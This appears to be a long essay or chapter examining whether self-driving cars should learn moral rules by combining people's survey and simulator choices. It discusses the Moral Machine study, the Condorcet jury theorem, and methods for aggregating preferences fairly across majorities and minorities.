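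People's choices can depend on how they use the road. Besides their own experiments, Mayer and colleagues discuss a virtual reality study in which people who saw an accident from the passenger's seat were less willing to send the car off a cliff than those who saw it from a pedestrian's position. Even a perfect random sample of licensed drivers would leave out cyclists who don't drive.

A worldwide rule also requires deciding how much each country should count. Weighting by visitors gives the most influence to countries such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, and weighting by population lets China and India outvote almost everyone else. Awad and colleagues consider each method justifiable but open to criticism. The next table uses three invented countries that disagree about a rule to show how much the result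 can depend on the weighting.

| Country | Support for the rule | Share of visitors | Equal share | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40% | 10% | 33.3% | 80% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 33.3% | 19% |
| Small | 70% | 10% | 33.3% | 1% |
| **Combined support** | | **59%** | **57%** | **44%** |

The rule passes under the first two methods and fails under the third, although people's opinions are the same in all three. Statistical analysis cannot determine which method is right, because choosing a method means deciding how much say each person or country should have.

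For everyday driving, the best starting point is the choices of the people who live where the car drives, including those who never drive. They bear most of the risk, and they know the roads. Cyclists would still need a national minimum passing distance to protect them in towns where everybody passes close, though residents could ask for more room. Another reason to set the minimum nationally is that most voters can replace the people who make national rules, which nobody can do for a cluster of countries or for the visitors to a website.

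### People who are affected but seldom asked

Habla and colleagues cite a World Health Organization report that road crashes kill more than 1.35 million people a year and are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. But their own survey included no one under 18, and Awad and colleagues excluded anyone who gave an age under 15 from their analysis of age.

In crash dilemmas, this may not hurt children much, because adults already want to protect them. The four characters that Moral Machine visitors spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. But in ordinary driving, slowing down past a playground delays adults and mostly benefits children, and adults who would save a child in an imaginary crash may still not want to arrive two minutes late. Researchers could interview older children and ask parents to answer for younger ones, but parents also drive and may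 have mixed motives.

Pedestrians in poorer countries are missing for different reasons, such as cost, language and lack of internet access. Their absence could change the result, because respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who cross illegally. Awad and colleagues attribute this tolerance to their experience of lower compliance with rules. A worldwide average taken from mostly rich visitors would count more heavily against jaywalkers, and this would most affect people in places with no legal crossing. Even the respondents from poorer countries had a phone or computer and time to play, so they may know little about walking to work along a main road.

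People who answered in 2016 and 2017 may also have changed their minds since. In a manuscript version of their paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that preferences could change once self-driving cars start making such decisions and the victims are real people. Researchers therefore have to repeat the survey from time to time, even if the original sample was well drawn.

### What should a car do at a border?

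France is in the Southern cluster and Germany in the Western one, so a car that followed local preferences would have to change its rule at the border. The change could affect who is hit, even though people in both countries prefer to spare the young and to save more lives. Suppose sparing a child rather than a pensioner counts for as much as saving 1.2 extra lives in France and 0.8 in Germany. A car that must hit either one child or two pensioners would then hit the pensioners in France and the child in Germany.

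The car could instead keep the rule of the country where it is registered. Then French and German cars on the same street in Strasbourg would treat the same child differently, and her parents would have no vote on the German rule. Following local law is fairer to the people at risk, and drivers already do this with speed limits. It is also easier to enforce, because the police need to know only one rule.

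Neighbouring countries could agree on a common rule, so that engineers wouldn't have to make the car switch rules at the bridge. Agreement would be easiest on preferences the countries already share, such as saving humans before pets. It would be hardest on how to weigh age against numbers. If they compromised by counting a child's youth as exactly one extra life, the rule would not settle whether the car should save the child or the two pensioners.

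Local preferences shouldn't automatically decide everything, either. According to *What should AI see?* (2022), following regional intuitions may lead to moral relativism, while following the majority's may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. For instance, Awad and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. A car that followed local opinion would become more willing to hit a homeless person when it entered such a country, and few people would find that acceptable.

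### A sample of one

A car that learns from its owner avoids most of these problems. For choices that affect only her, such as the route, her answers don't need weighting because she is the only person the data has to represent.

A self-driving car that learns ethical choices from its owner makes decisions that also affect cyclists and everyone else on the road, and her views are a sample of one from that group. She is in the data because she bought a car, which makes her even less representative than the volunteers who visited the Moral Machine website. Learning more about her makes the car's model of her more accurate, but it doesn't make her more typical of road users.

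A city full of such cars would also combine people's preferences, though nobody would have designed the method. Each owner's values would affect a cyclist about as often as that owner drove past. Someone who drives 30,000 miles a year would have three times the influence of someone who drives 10,000, and a person without a car would have none.

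## Are people's recorded choices a guide to what is right?

Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what people choose. A car can learn right conduct from those choices only if they reflect what people think is right and if those moral views are a good guide to how the car should behave.

### Answers on a form and choices at the wheel

Surveys about imaginary crashes record what people say is right. Researchers use driving simulators and virtual reality headsets to study what people do. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* treats this as a separate line of research.

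In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a virtual car through fog at 36 km/h. One adult stood in one lane and two, four or six adults in the other, and drivers had four seconds to pick a lane. Only 7 drivers hit the larger group when it had two or six people, and 12 did when it had four. In other trials, the only way to avoid a group was to drive off a cliff. About half the drivers went over the cliff even for the smallest group, and more did as the group grew to about five.

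These drivers were more generous than the people who told researchers which car they would buy. But driving off a virtual cliff doesn't hurt the driver, and some participants said afterwards they thought the car was too slow to kill a pedestrian.

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) showed 85 people the same kinds of dilemma both as a realistic street and as text. Half wore headsets and had about four seconds to answer, while the other half used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second group of 93 people wore headsets and sometimes had less than two seconds. Across all versions, participants saved children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The second group valued elderly people more in the realistic street than in text, perhaps because the virtual elderly people were hard to tell from other adults.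 Otherwise the format made little difference, at least among these participants, who were mostly students.

Severe time pressure did weaken the preference for the young. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a likely reason. In that study, 105 people had either four seconds or one second to choose between two obstacles. When one lane was empty, drivers with four seconds hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials, and drivers with one second hit it in 12.0%. The researchers also fitted a weight to each kind of obstacle, and the range of weights was half as wide with one second as with four. A program trained on the rushed choices would wrongly estimate that people cared half as much about the differences between humans, animals and objects, when they had only made more mistakes.

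Mistakes can even make drivers appear to reject a view they hold. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, gave 16 people driving at 45 miles per hour in a simulator two seconds to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one. Only 43% hit the one. But another 16 drivers met the same five pedestrians with the other lane empty, and six still hit them. If the same share of the first 16 could not react in time, only about ten made a choice, and seven of those ten spared the five. The samples are tiny, so this correction is rough. But in the first group, the drivers who hit five people agreed about as strongly as the others that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible.

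Habit also affects the choices people make. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 American students drive towards a bus and a truck, one of which pulled out into their lane. The researchers counted a response as minimising harm if it spared the bus. Students spared the bus about 80% of the time when they could do so by going straight or turning right, but only 40% of the time when they had to turn left. Americans drive on the right and tend to swerve that way, so a car that copied these students would endanger bus passengers when sparing them meant turning left. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which 69% of people chose the less harmful option in a survey and 44% did so in a simulator.

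For crash dilemmas, a questionnaire is probably a better record of a driver's moral view than how she swerves in a crash, which also reflects her reflexes. The case for observing conduct is stronger in everyday traffic, where a driver stuck behind a cyclist has time to think and her actions show how much delay she will really accept.

### The option to treat people equally

A questionnaire can still distort people's views by leaving out the answer they want to give. The Moral Machine, for instance, gave visitors no way to say that a self-driving car should ignore people's sex.

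In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose which of two groups the car would kill, and the others could also ask it to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of the people who had to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could ask for equal treatment did so.

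The third option may have been popular because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study in which 843 Americans could choose to have the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), although 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives over one that also considered age, sex and status.

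Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed racial bias. That would not mean that the visitors wanted cars on the road to act on that bias.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, answered that the wording still mattered. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds much better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though the policy is the same. The less flattering wording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also pointed out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

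They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after the dilemmas, had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter. Putting a slider in the middle meant treating both groups equally. The middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, but for age most visitors favoured the young. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but preferred equality on the sliders.

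The sliders may understate support for equality, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Bigman and Gray's first wording probably overstates it. But neither method gives a designer much reason to build in a preference about sex, fitness or status. Age is harder to decide, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users did not. A survey can therefore support either rule, depending on how researchers ask the question.

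"Equal treatment" is also an incomplete instruction. The philosopher Norbert Paulo argues in a later paper with Bigman that people can understand it in different ways, and proposes impartiality as a better concept. If a car must hit either one pensioner or five children, tossing a coin gives all six people the same chance of survival, while counting each life equally saves the children. Both rules ignore age, and a survey that offers only "treat them equally" cannot show which one people want.

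### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

Researchers usually ask each survey question once and treat the answer as the person's view. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking the same questions again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment in dilemmas like the trolley problem. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers included the same six pairs in every session, shuffling the order of the patients and their features to make the pairs harder to recognise.

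In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would give two different answers 24% of the time if asked the same question twice, so a single survey is an unreliable record of what she thinks about a difficult case.

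Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers varied. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, and they wavered most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Someone torn between two patients may not have a settled preference for a survey to find.

The instability also affects the models. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% to 83% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% to 78% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement arises because each model had just 60 answers to learn from. Even when simulated participants followed one fixed rule perfectly, their models agreed on only 89% of pairs.

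*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some gradually came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Models of the least stable participants made more errors, and these errors grew over time.

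If a person's answers to the same question vary at random, a machine can ask several times and use the most common answer. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently each time, has a 98% chance of giving it at least three times out of five. But if she has thought about the question and changed her mind, combining her old and new answers gives weight to a view she has rejected. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone are poor evidence of why someone changed their answer, and a designer has to know why before deciding which answer the machine should follow. One solution is to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

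### Condorcet's jury theorem

Random changes of mind matter less when many people answer. Suppose 60% of people favour a rule, and each person gives an answer contrary to their own view 14% of the time. The recorded support is about 57%, still a majority. Conitzer and colleagues went further, arguing that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's judgments are combined. They were answering the worry that a machine trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. If the mistakes cancel out, the machine could be better than any of the people who taught it.

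The mathematical basis for this hope is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. As Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets it out, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is equally likely to be right, that likelihood is above 50%, and nobody's vote is influenced by anyone else's or by any outside factor. The chance that the majority is right then rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches certainty. For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is:

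P(at least 51 right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101 ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 101 voters are right. On average about 61 are right, and the number rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With a million such voters, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

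A shared prejudice can make each person more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a town might vote on whether cars should wait behind cyclists on narrow roads when most residents wrongly believe that a close pass is harmless. If waiting is right, each resident is more likely than not to vote the wrong way, and asking more residents makes the wrong result more likely.

Shared information can also spoil the result when people are usually right. One standard model adds an "opinion leader", such as a politician, a newspaper or a popular video. Each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgment. The table shows the model's results when the leader is right 60% of the time, as is each voter when judging on her own.

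| Chance that each voter copies the leader | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 62% | 60% |

If voters copy a leader 30% of the time and are otherwise right 60% of the time, a majority of 10,001 of them is no more likely to be right than one voter. When the leader is wrong, only the 70% who ignore him can be right, and 60% of 70% is 42%, less than half. For these voters, the theorem's guarantee fails once the chance of copying reaches one in six, because five-sixths of 60% is 50%. Karge shows that when the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the chance of copying. A correlation of one in 36, or about 0.03, is therefore enough to remove the guarantee, and few surveys could rule out a correlation that small.

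*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a similar warning about unanimity. In its simulation, 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000.

The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction, as an opinion leader can. The Moral Machine offered none of its visitors an option for equal treatment, and a million more visitors would not have corrected for that.

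### Is there a right answer for the majority to find?

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct regardless of what the voters think. This is easy to accept for a jury, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. Someone who thinks moral truth is just what a society approves of can't use the theorem to defend aggregation, because on that view the majority is right by definition, so its size adds no evidence.

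Someone who believes in independent moral truths still needs a reason to think that people are right more often than wrong. This is hard to check, because no later discovery shows how much room a cyclist was owed, whereas new evidence sometimes shows that a jury made a mistake. People seem reliable on easy questions, such as whether to save a human before a pet, but designers hardly need a million votes to answer those. People's reliability is most in doubt on the hard questions.

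*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold in general, unless better-informed voters get more weight. For factual questions, a test could identify those voters. A test of moral competence would need an answer key, and whoever wrote the key would already have decided the moral questions that the vote was meant to settle. A designer could still test voters' knowledge of the facts behind a moral choice, such as how dangerous a close pass is.

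### What is common and what is ethical

Etzioni and Etzioni reject the idea that cars should learn from millions of drivers. They argue that observing people teaches a machine what is common, not what is ethical, and that a car that copies drivers may well speed, tailgate and engage in road rage. Many drivers share these mistakes, so collecting more data doesn't remove them. If drivers average 56 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, recording more of them only makes the estimate of 56 more precise. The Etzionis also suspect that drivers in a sudden crash act by reflex, which fits the simulator evidence.

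The Etzionis' objection is much stronger against recorded behaviour than against recorded judgments. A man who tailgates may agree that tailgating is wrong, so a car could learn from a survey to keep its distance even if most of the people surveyed tailgate. The Etzionis extend their objection to surveys by citing people who approved of self-sacrificing cars but didn't want to ride in one. But those people were selfish in what they wanted to buy, not in their moral judgments, which is a reason to ask people what is right instead of what they would buy.

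Common practice can also be better than the official rule. Most of the driving specialists who gave a view on the narrow road case favoured overtaking the cyclist, even if that meant crossing a double line. A car that learned only from the law would miss any good reasons for doing so.

### From "is" to "ought"

*Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, argues that designers cannot derive what a machine ought to do from facts about what people value. This objection would apply even if every survey were accurate and nobody were prejudiced. The authors would get ethical principles from reasoning and use observation to supply the facts needed to apply them. One of their principles asks whether a person's reasons for acting would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same. A driver who skips a queue of merging cars to save time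 fails this test, because it saves time only while the others wait. Even if observation showed that most drivers skip the queue, that would not make it acceptable.

The objection is logically sound. "Most people would have the car swerve" does not imply "the car ought to swerve" without a further premise, such as "cars ought to do what most people would have them do". Faulhaber and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that making machines mimic humans to please customers may be a naturalistic fallacy, a mistaken step from what is natural or usual to what is good. But they also present their results as a basis for the moral algorithms in self-driving cars.

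Still, the objection shows only that aggregation needs a premise about why people's choices should count. Its defenders can try to use Condorcet's theorem to argue that those choices are evidence of what is right, because a large majority is probably right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson also need premises, and people disagree about moral principles at least as much as about crashes.

Hubert Etienne goes further in *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021). He considers the website's data unfit to support ethical or legal decisions about cars, and thinks it a fallacy to settle ethical questions by combining preferences, as the voting system built on those data does. He also complains that the experiment's fame has drawn attention away from other moral problems with self-driving cars. This last complaint is fair, but it is a reason to ask people about ordinary driving as well rather than to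 stop asking them.

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong about the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends argue that even if everyone agreed, correctly, on what a car should do in a particular crash dilemma, it would not follow that engineers should train cars to do it. This is because training that changes a car's behaviour in one situation can change it in others.

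An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Engineers train a fleet to swerve away from crowds, which saves four lives in a real dilemma that occurs once in a billion miles. Over the same distance, the cars mistake shadows for crowds 100 times, and one in 20 of these needless swerves kills somebody. The training then kills five people for every four it saves. The public gave the right answer to the dilemma but was never asked about swerves caused by shadows.

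### Aggregation as a fair procedure

Defenders of aggregation need not claim that majorities find moral truths. Karge notes that people who combine opinions by voting may be looking for the correct answer or for a fair process. Conitzer and colleagues say that a successful moral AI does not have to dictate one true answer where people disagree.

On this view, aggregation works like an election. People who disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist still have to share the road, and a car cannot leave two gaps at once. If the rule counts everyone's view equally, those who lose have a reason to accept it even if they think it is mistaken, just as voters can accept a government they voted against. This also answers the objection about "is" and "ought" by adding the premise that people who must live under a common rule are entitled to an equal say in it. Many people who would never call the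 majority wise accept that premise.

This is the best argument for aggregation, but it requires more of the data than an accurate record of preferences. The people affected must have had a say and known what their answers were for, and the options must have included the ones they wanted. The Moral Machine does badly on all three. Its respondents were volunteers answering dilemmas on a website, with no sign that they were making a rule for their streets. It also had no option for equal treatment, which is as serious a fault as leaving a popular candidate off the ballot.

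A fair vote can still produce a bad rule, so most defenders of voting would accept some limits on it. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) note that the German ethics commission rules out decisions based on personal features such as age or sex, even though participants in many experiments, including their own, favoured children. Such a limit can't come from the survey it restricts, so someone has to defend it with moral reasons, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would want.

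### The same objections to learning from one user

A car that learns from its owner has most of these problems too. Her swerve in an emergency is as weak a guide to her values as anyone else's is to theirs. She may also want the car to ignore sex and status, but she can't express that if the program only lets her choose which person to hit. The Etzionis' objection to copying the crowd also applies to their own ethics bot, because a machine that observes one driver learns only what she usually does. They can reply that the bot isn't meant to discover what is right, but that is an argument about who may decide, like the argument from fair procedure, and it doesn't address the danger to the cyclist.

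Unstable choices are a bigger problem when a car learns from one user, because nobody else's choices can offset hers on a bad day, though the car can ask her again. A single user also lacks the advantage of majority voting that Condorcet's theorem describes. If people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 people is right 98% of the time.

But where people are usually wrong, copying her is much safer, because she is right 40% of the time and the majority only 2%. If a designer thinks the two situations equally likely, either method gives a car a 50% chance of doing the right thing. Cars taught by separate owners, though, would make a mixture of good and bad choices, while cars that follow a common rule would nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong. A mistake in the common rule could do more harm before anyone noticed it, but regulators could correct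 it by changing that one rule instead of finding the mistakes in millions of privately taught cars.

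## What happens to minorities when choices are combined?

Under a rule that counts everyone equally, the same people can still lose every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives the simplest case, in which 51% of voters agree with each other on every question and so win every decision by majority vote, however the other 49% vote. Averaging everyone's preference vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, seems gentler because the minority's preferences count towards the result. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) calculates how much influence averaging gives a minority.

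### Two groups and one average

Their model has a majority whose members all share one preference vector and a minority whose members all share another. Every vector has a length of 1, so nobody gains influence by having a longer one. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and the car follows the average:

average vector = α × minority's vector + (1 − α) × majority's vector

Only the direction of a vector affects which option scores highest, so the angle between two groups' vectors measures how much the groups disagree. They agree on every case at 0 degrees and disagree on every case at 180 degrees. In between, the share of cases they disagree on is the angle divided by 180, provided that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction.

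Feffer and colleagues count only the disputed cases. The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it goes against the majority, it sides with the minority. This gives a simple formula:

minority's share of disputes = angle between the majority's vector and the average ÷ angle between the two groups' vectors

Suppose 70% of a town cares only about how fast cars travel and 30% cares only about how much room they leave cyclists. The two groups' preference vectors are at 90 degrees to each other. The average vector has a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on room, which puts it 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes, those in which the difference in room is more than 2.3 times the difference in speed.

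The next table repeats the calculation for a 30% minority at other angles.

| Angle between groups | Cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Minority's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

A minority that disagrees more sharply loses more influence, because opposing weights cancel. Suppose the cyclists in the town come to think that speed is bad in itself, so that their vector has a weight of −0.87 on speed and 0.5 on room. It is now 150 degrees from the majority's vector. Their dislike of speed cuts its weight in the average from 0.7 to 0.44, but the weight on room falls by half, from 0.3 to 0.15. Their main effect is now to shorten the average vector, which doesn't change how the car drives. At 180 degrees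 that is their only effect, and the car drives exactly as it would if the minority had never answered.

Winning less than a proportional share is not necessarily unfair. A majority vote on each case would give this minority nothing, and people often accept majority votes. But voters can replace an elected government at the next election, while an AI may use one vector to settle thousands of disputes between the same two groups. The minority has a stronger claim to win some of those disputes than it would have to win a single one.

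### When people answer strategically

These figures assume that people answer honestly, and the minority does worse when people answer strategically. If the cyclists report that they care only about room, the drivers can pretend to dislike leaving room by reporting weights of 0.90 on speed and −0.43 on room. Seventy per cent of −0.43 cancels 30% of 1, so the average weight on room is zero and the car's choices depend only on speed, as the drivers wanted. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always find an answer that makes the average match its true view, whatever the minority reports.

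The minority can misreport too. When its view is 150 degrees from that of an honest majority, it does best by understating its dislike of speed and answering as if it were at about 115 degrees. That raises its share of disputes won from 12.5% to about 17%. But the majority can then change its own answers. An outcome is stable only if neither group could do better by changing its answers alone. In any stable outcome, the average must match the majority's true view, since otherwise the majority would change its answers, so the majority wins every dispute.

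Such an outcome exists only when:

angle between the groups < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

For a 30% minority, the limit is about 155 degrees. The minority can pull the average at most about 25 degrees (the arcsine) away from whatever the majority reports, so it can always bring the average to within 155 degrees of its own view. If the majority's true view is further away than that, the minority keeps changing its answer to pull the average closer, and the majority keeps changing its answer to pull it back. Larger minorities can pull the average further, and at 45% the limit falls to about 125 degrees.

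Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not coordinate, because the same answers serve each of them individually. This is hard to believe of a survey with a million visitors, because each visitor barely moves the average and would have to know roughly where it points. An organised campaign is more plausible, such as a motoring club telling its members how to answer.

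Anyone who wanted to skew the result would have to cheat through pairwise comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of cheating in a common method of training AI models on human raters' comparisons. It shows that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else, for example by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. In driving, someone who wanted cars to pass closely might claim to care enormously about cars staying in lane.

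### How far apart are people?

Unlike in the two-group model, real groups are not uniform, their vectors differ in length, and cases are not evenly spread. On a road where the room left for cyclists varies a lot and speed hardly varies, the cyclists would win more than 26% of disputes. Feffer and colleagues chose the simple model to expose a weakness in averaging. They say that variation within groups would not remove that weakness, but the size of the problem depends on how much people disagree.

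In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much countries' moral preferences differ by fitting one vector to each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data. The average angle between two countries was 21 degrees and the largest was 54. Even at 54 degrees, a 30% minority in the two-group model would win about 29% of disputes, so averaging across countries hardly hurts anyone by this measure.

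But a country's vector is an average, so it hides how much minorities inside the country differ from the majority. Keswani and colleagues had studied how 404 people chose between kidney patients, and Baharav and colleagues also fitted a vector to each of these people. The vectors were 57 degrees apart on average and up to 147 degrees apart, although some of that spread is probably error from fitting each vector to one person's answers. The residents of one town may therefore differ more from one another than the averages of 137 countries do.

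How much countries disagree also depends on which features are included. As a deliberate stress test, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two of the 24 Moral Machine features that spread the countries out most, the presence of large women and of male executives. Some countries' vectors then pointed in opposite directions, and the plain average gave the worst-served country only 0.4 times its proportional share of agreement.

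### Four other ways to combine the groups

Several methods treat the minority differently than a plain average does. The table shows their results in the two-group model with a 30% minority, assuming people answer honestly.

| Method | Minority's share of disputes at 90° | At 150° | Can a group gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% | Yes |
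| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% | No |
| One person at random | 30% on average | 30% on average | No |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the vector with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's vectors. The plain average instead minimises squared distance. If 70% of people share one vector and 30% share another, the angular mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, however far apart they are. Baharav and colleagues proved that with any number of groups, each group will agree with the car in at least a share of comparisons equal to its share of people, if cases are evenly spread. Nobody had been sure that a single fixed vector could do this.

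The guarantee protects small groups less than it seems to, because it counts all comparisons, including undisputed ones, and a group's entitlement shrinks with its size. In the stress test, the angular mean gave the worst-served country 1.9 times its share, but that share was one in 137, so the result agreed with that country on only about 1.4% of comparisons. The majority can also still gain by misreporting its view. In the town with 30% cyclists, the drivers could bring the angular mean back to their true view by reporting a vector 39 degrees from it, on the side away from the cyclists' view.

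Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, at least in this model, but it does not protect the minority. More than half the population has the majority's weight on every feature, so every median equals the majority's weight. Feffer and colleagues suggest this may be worse than averaging, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in a method that gives raters little reason to misreport and, under extra assumptions, approaches the highest possible average welfare. The method does not guarantee a minority any particular share of decisions. They also found that any method that completely rules out strategic reporting may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters.

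Choosing one person at random and following her view lets a 30% minority decide 30% of disputes on average. Nobody gains by lying, since a false answer would matter only if the liar were picked. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have called the method "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance. If engineers drew one person just once and installed her vector in every car, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none. With a new draw for each case, two cyclists on the same road could get very different amounts of room for no reason that either could see. Random choice also gives a proportional share to views that deserve none. If one resident in a thousand thinks cyclists have no business on the road, his view would govern one pass in a thousand.

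A designer could instead choose the vector that gives the worst-off group the highest score. In the two-group model that is the midpoint, so the minority wins half the disputes whether it is 30% of the population or 1%. This protects small groups, but a 99% majority might reasonably object to losing half the time. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a group, because a faction that registered separately would gain a lot.

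Worst-off rules may protect small groups less than the model suggests. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined a method that trains a language model to serve its lowest-scoring group, and found that it served a minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrank. The method has to learn what the group wants from very few examples. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that methods that minimise the largest training error of any group can still leave the other groups far from the best results they could have had. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that raters can manipulate a worst-off rule too.

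### Taking turns

The methods so far apply one rule, or one person's rule, to every decision. Chandak and colleagues instead studied rules that take into account who won earlier decisions. In one of them, Sequential Phragmén, every voter earns virtual money at the same rate and each decision costs one unit. The first option whose supporters can jointly afford it wins, and they pay. If a 70% group and a 30% group always disagree, the larger group wins the first two decisions. The smaller group has then saved enough to win the third, and over many decisions it wins 30%.

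They tested several such rules on the Moral Machine data, using a model for each of 197 countries as a voter. They ran 100 rounds with 100 options each, selected so that the countries would disagree. The proportional rules gave more equal results than choosing the most popular option each time, and left countries near the bottom more satisfied. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. It made the same choice as the popularity vote in 84% of rounds, so equal representation in the data did not lead to proportional influence over the decisions.

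Turn-taking suits a fleet of cars less well than a committee that hires a colleague every year, because how a car treats a cyclist would depend on who had won the previous disputes. If a crash harms someone, her group's winning the next dispute does not compensate her. People may also still gain by misreporting their preferences. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in their setting, which does not use lotteries, can be strategy-proof.

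In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to make each option's chance of winning proportional to its support. Ideally, an option that 30% of people rank first would have a 30% chance of winning, as it does when one person drawn at random decides. But totals from pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each option first, because different populations can produce the same totals. Kim and colleagues therefore find the largest share of people who could rank each option first, which is the option's lowest share of the vote in any pairwise contest. They then set the probabilities in proportion to these maximum shares.

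The 100 residents who ranked the three ways of dealing with a cyclist show how this works.

| Option | Residents who rank it first | Lowest share in a pairwise contest | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Wide gap | 25% | 60% | 44% |
| Narrow gap | 35% | 35% | 26% |

Waiting and the narrow gap have the most first-place rankings but get about three-quarters of their proportional share, while the wide gap gets more than its share. A majority prefers the wide gap to each of the others, so a rule that always picked such an option would give waiting and the narrow gap no chance. Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can both guarantee every group part of its share and always pick the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. They offer an adjustable setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other.

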